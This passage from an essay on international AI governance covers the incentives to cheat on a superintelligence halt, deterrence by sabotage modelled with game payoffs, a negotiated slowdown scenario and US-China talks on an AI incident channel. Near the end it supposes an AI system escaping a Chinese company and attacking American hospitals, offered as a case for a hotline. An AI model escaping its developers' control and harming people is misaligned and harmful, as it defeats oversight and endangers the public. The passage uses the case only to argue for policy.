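Other countries may also catch a cheating country before it wins, which lowers *w*. A secret project needs time, and it cannot draw openly on the rest of the world's research. But recursive self-improvement could shorten that time. If AI made the two-year project in the earlier example three times as fast, it would finish in eight months, the chance of catching it would fall from 71% to 34%, and cheating would be worthwhile again. So the objection is much stronger against an agreement signed after AI can do most AI research than against one signed before.

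### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also hold back without a treaty, for fear of attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI. A rival that lost control of a powerful system would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could threaten everyone else's survival. States would therefore disable rival projects that came too close to such an advantage, and a state that expected this would have little reason to start one. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

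In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say such a standoff may arise by default. Sabotage could begin with hackers corrupting a model and escalate to attacks on data centres or chip factories. As precedents, they cite the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons work and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how this could work without trust. Suppose a restrained state can disable 75% of its rival's attempts to race. A failed attempt is worth nothing to the racer and restores the restrained state's 3 points. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 1 point (0.25 × 4) instead of 4, which is less than the 3 points from restraint. Restraint against a racing rival is worth 2.25 points (0.75 × 3) instead of 0, slightly more than the 2 points from joining the race. Each state therefore does better by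 showing restraint, whether or not the other races.

If sabotage succeeds only half the time, restraint against a racing rival has a payoff of 1.5, and joining the race is once again the better response. The game is then a stag hunt, in which restraint depends on trusting the rival to hold back too. These payoffs also leave out the harm from retaliation.

Barnett and Scher point out that the standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Both conditions may fail, because satellite images do not show advances in training methods and developers can protect their data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A government that is unwilling to risk nuclear war over a data centre may also fail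 to convince its rival that it would strike.

False alarms are another danger. Suppose one in 50 suspicious data centres is secretly working on superintelligence, and spies identify 90% of these but also accuse 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 sites, they would accuse 18 guilty ones and 49 innocent ones. If every accused site were attacked, nearly three quarters of the attacks would hit innocent sites, and the victims might well retaliate.

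Deterrence also requires a clear limit that rivals know not to cross, and nobody has set one. In August 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) was still recommending an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop Chinese development. A treaty would help even if it relied on the same threats. Under the draft agreement, states would know which training runs could provoke an attack, and inspectors could clear many innocent sites.

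### A deal to go slowly

A less drastic agreement might let AI keep improving under supervision. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The nonprofit presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan as a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries advance slowly and safely.

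The scenario makes cheating less attractive in two ways. Companies publish their research so that none can hide a dangerous breakthrough. Each country also keeps its newest computers where the other could reach them if the deal collapsed, so a country that broke the agreement could lose the machines it needed to win.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret Chinese project would stay hidden and win at less than 10% in this scenario. The project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with about 200 million worldwide. If cheating had a 10% chance of success and every failure led to discovery and punishment, it would be worth −0.8 points in the earlier example.

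A reader of the group's blog objected that China would gain even from a failed secret project, because the agreement would have slowed the United States. But China would get the same slowdown by complying, so this is a reason for it to sign. A secret project would still have to bring enough extra benefit to justify the risk of punishment. The objection is stronger if China would sign only because it planned to cheat, since the United States would then have slowed down for a partner that never meant to comply.

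Supervised progress is probably easier for governments to accept than a halt, since their economies would keep benefiting from better AI, but it is harder to check. Inspectors enforcing a halt mainly have to find forbidden training and research, while those supervising progress also have to judge whether permitted training is slow and safe enough. Companies would also be much closer to superintelligence than under a halt if the agreement broke down.

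Either plan would give the American and Chinese governments extensive power to monitor computing. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse this power, but think the present course is worse, because a handful of people at one company could end up controlling superintelligence. Their argument is strongest if the alternative is superintelligence within a few years.

### Where diplomacy stands

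Public calls for a ban have gone much further than negotiations between governments. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Like the 2023 pause letter, the statement was not binding.

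On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and American accusations of AI theft as obstacles, but cites experts who see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

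Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. On 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a communication channel for incidents. The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese government confirmed both measures the next day but called them an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

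China has sounded more open to international rules than the United States, including at the UN Security Council in September. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) suggests that Beijing sees talks with the United States partly as a way to develop AI further. None of these positions commits China to a halt, and China gives up little by calling for shared rules while the United States refuses them.

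The two governments were still setting up the channel in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. The next round of talks was due that month, but neither government is known to have announced a result. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay.

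A hotline could prevent an accident from starting a conflict. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese company and attacked American hospitals, the Chinese government could explain what had happened before the United States mistook the attack for an act of war. A hotline would also make deterrence by sabotage less dangerous. But it would work only if the government responsible for the accident chose to call, and it would not show whether either country was racing in secret.

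Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their agreement that starts with steps like these: secure communication channels, annual confidential reports on the most dangerous AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. Advance notice would be a bigger commitment for both governments than a hotline, but each could compare the other's reports with what its own satellites and spies found.
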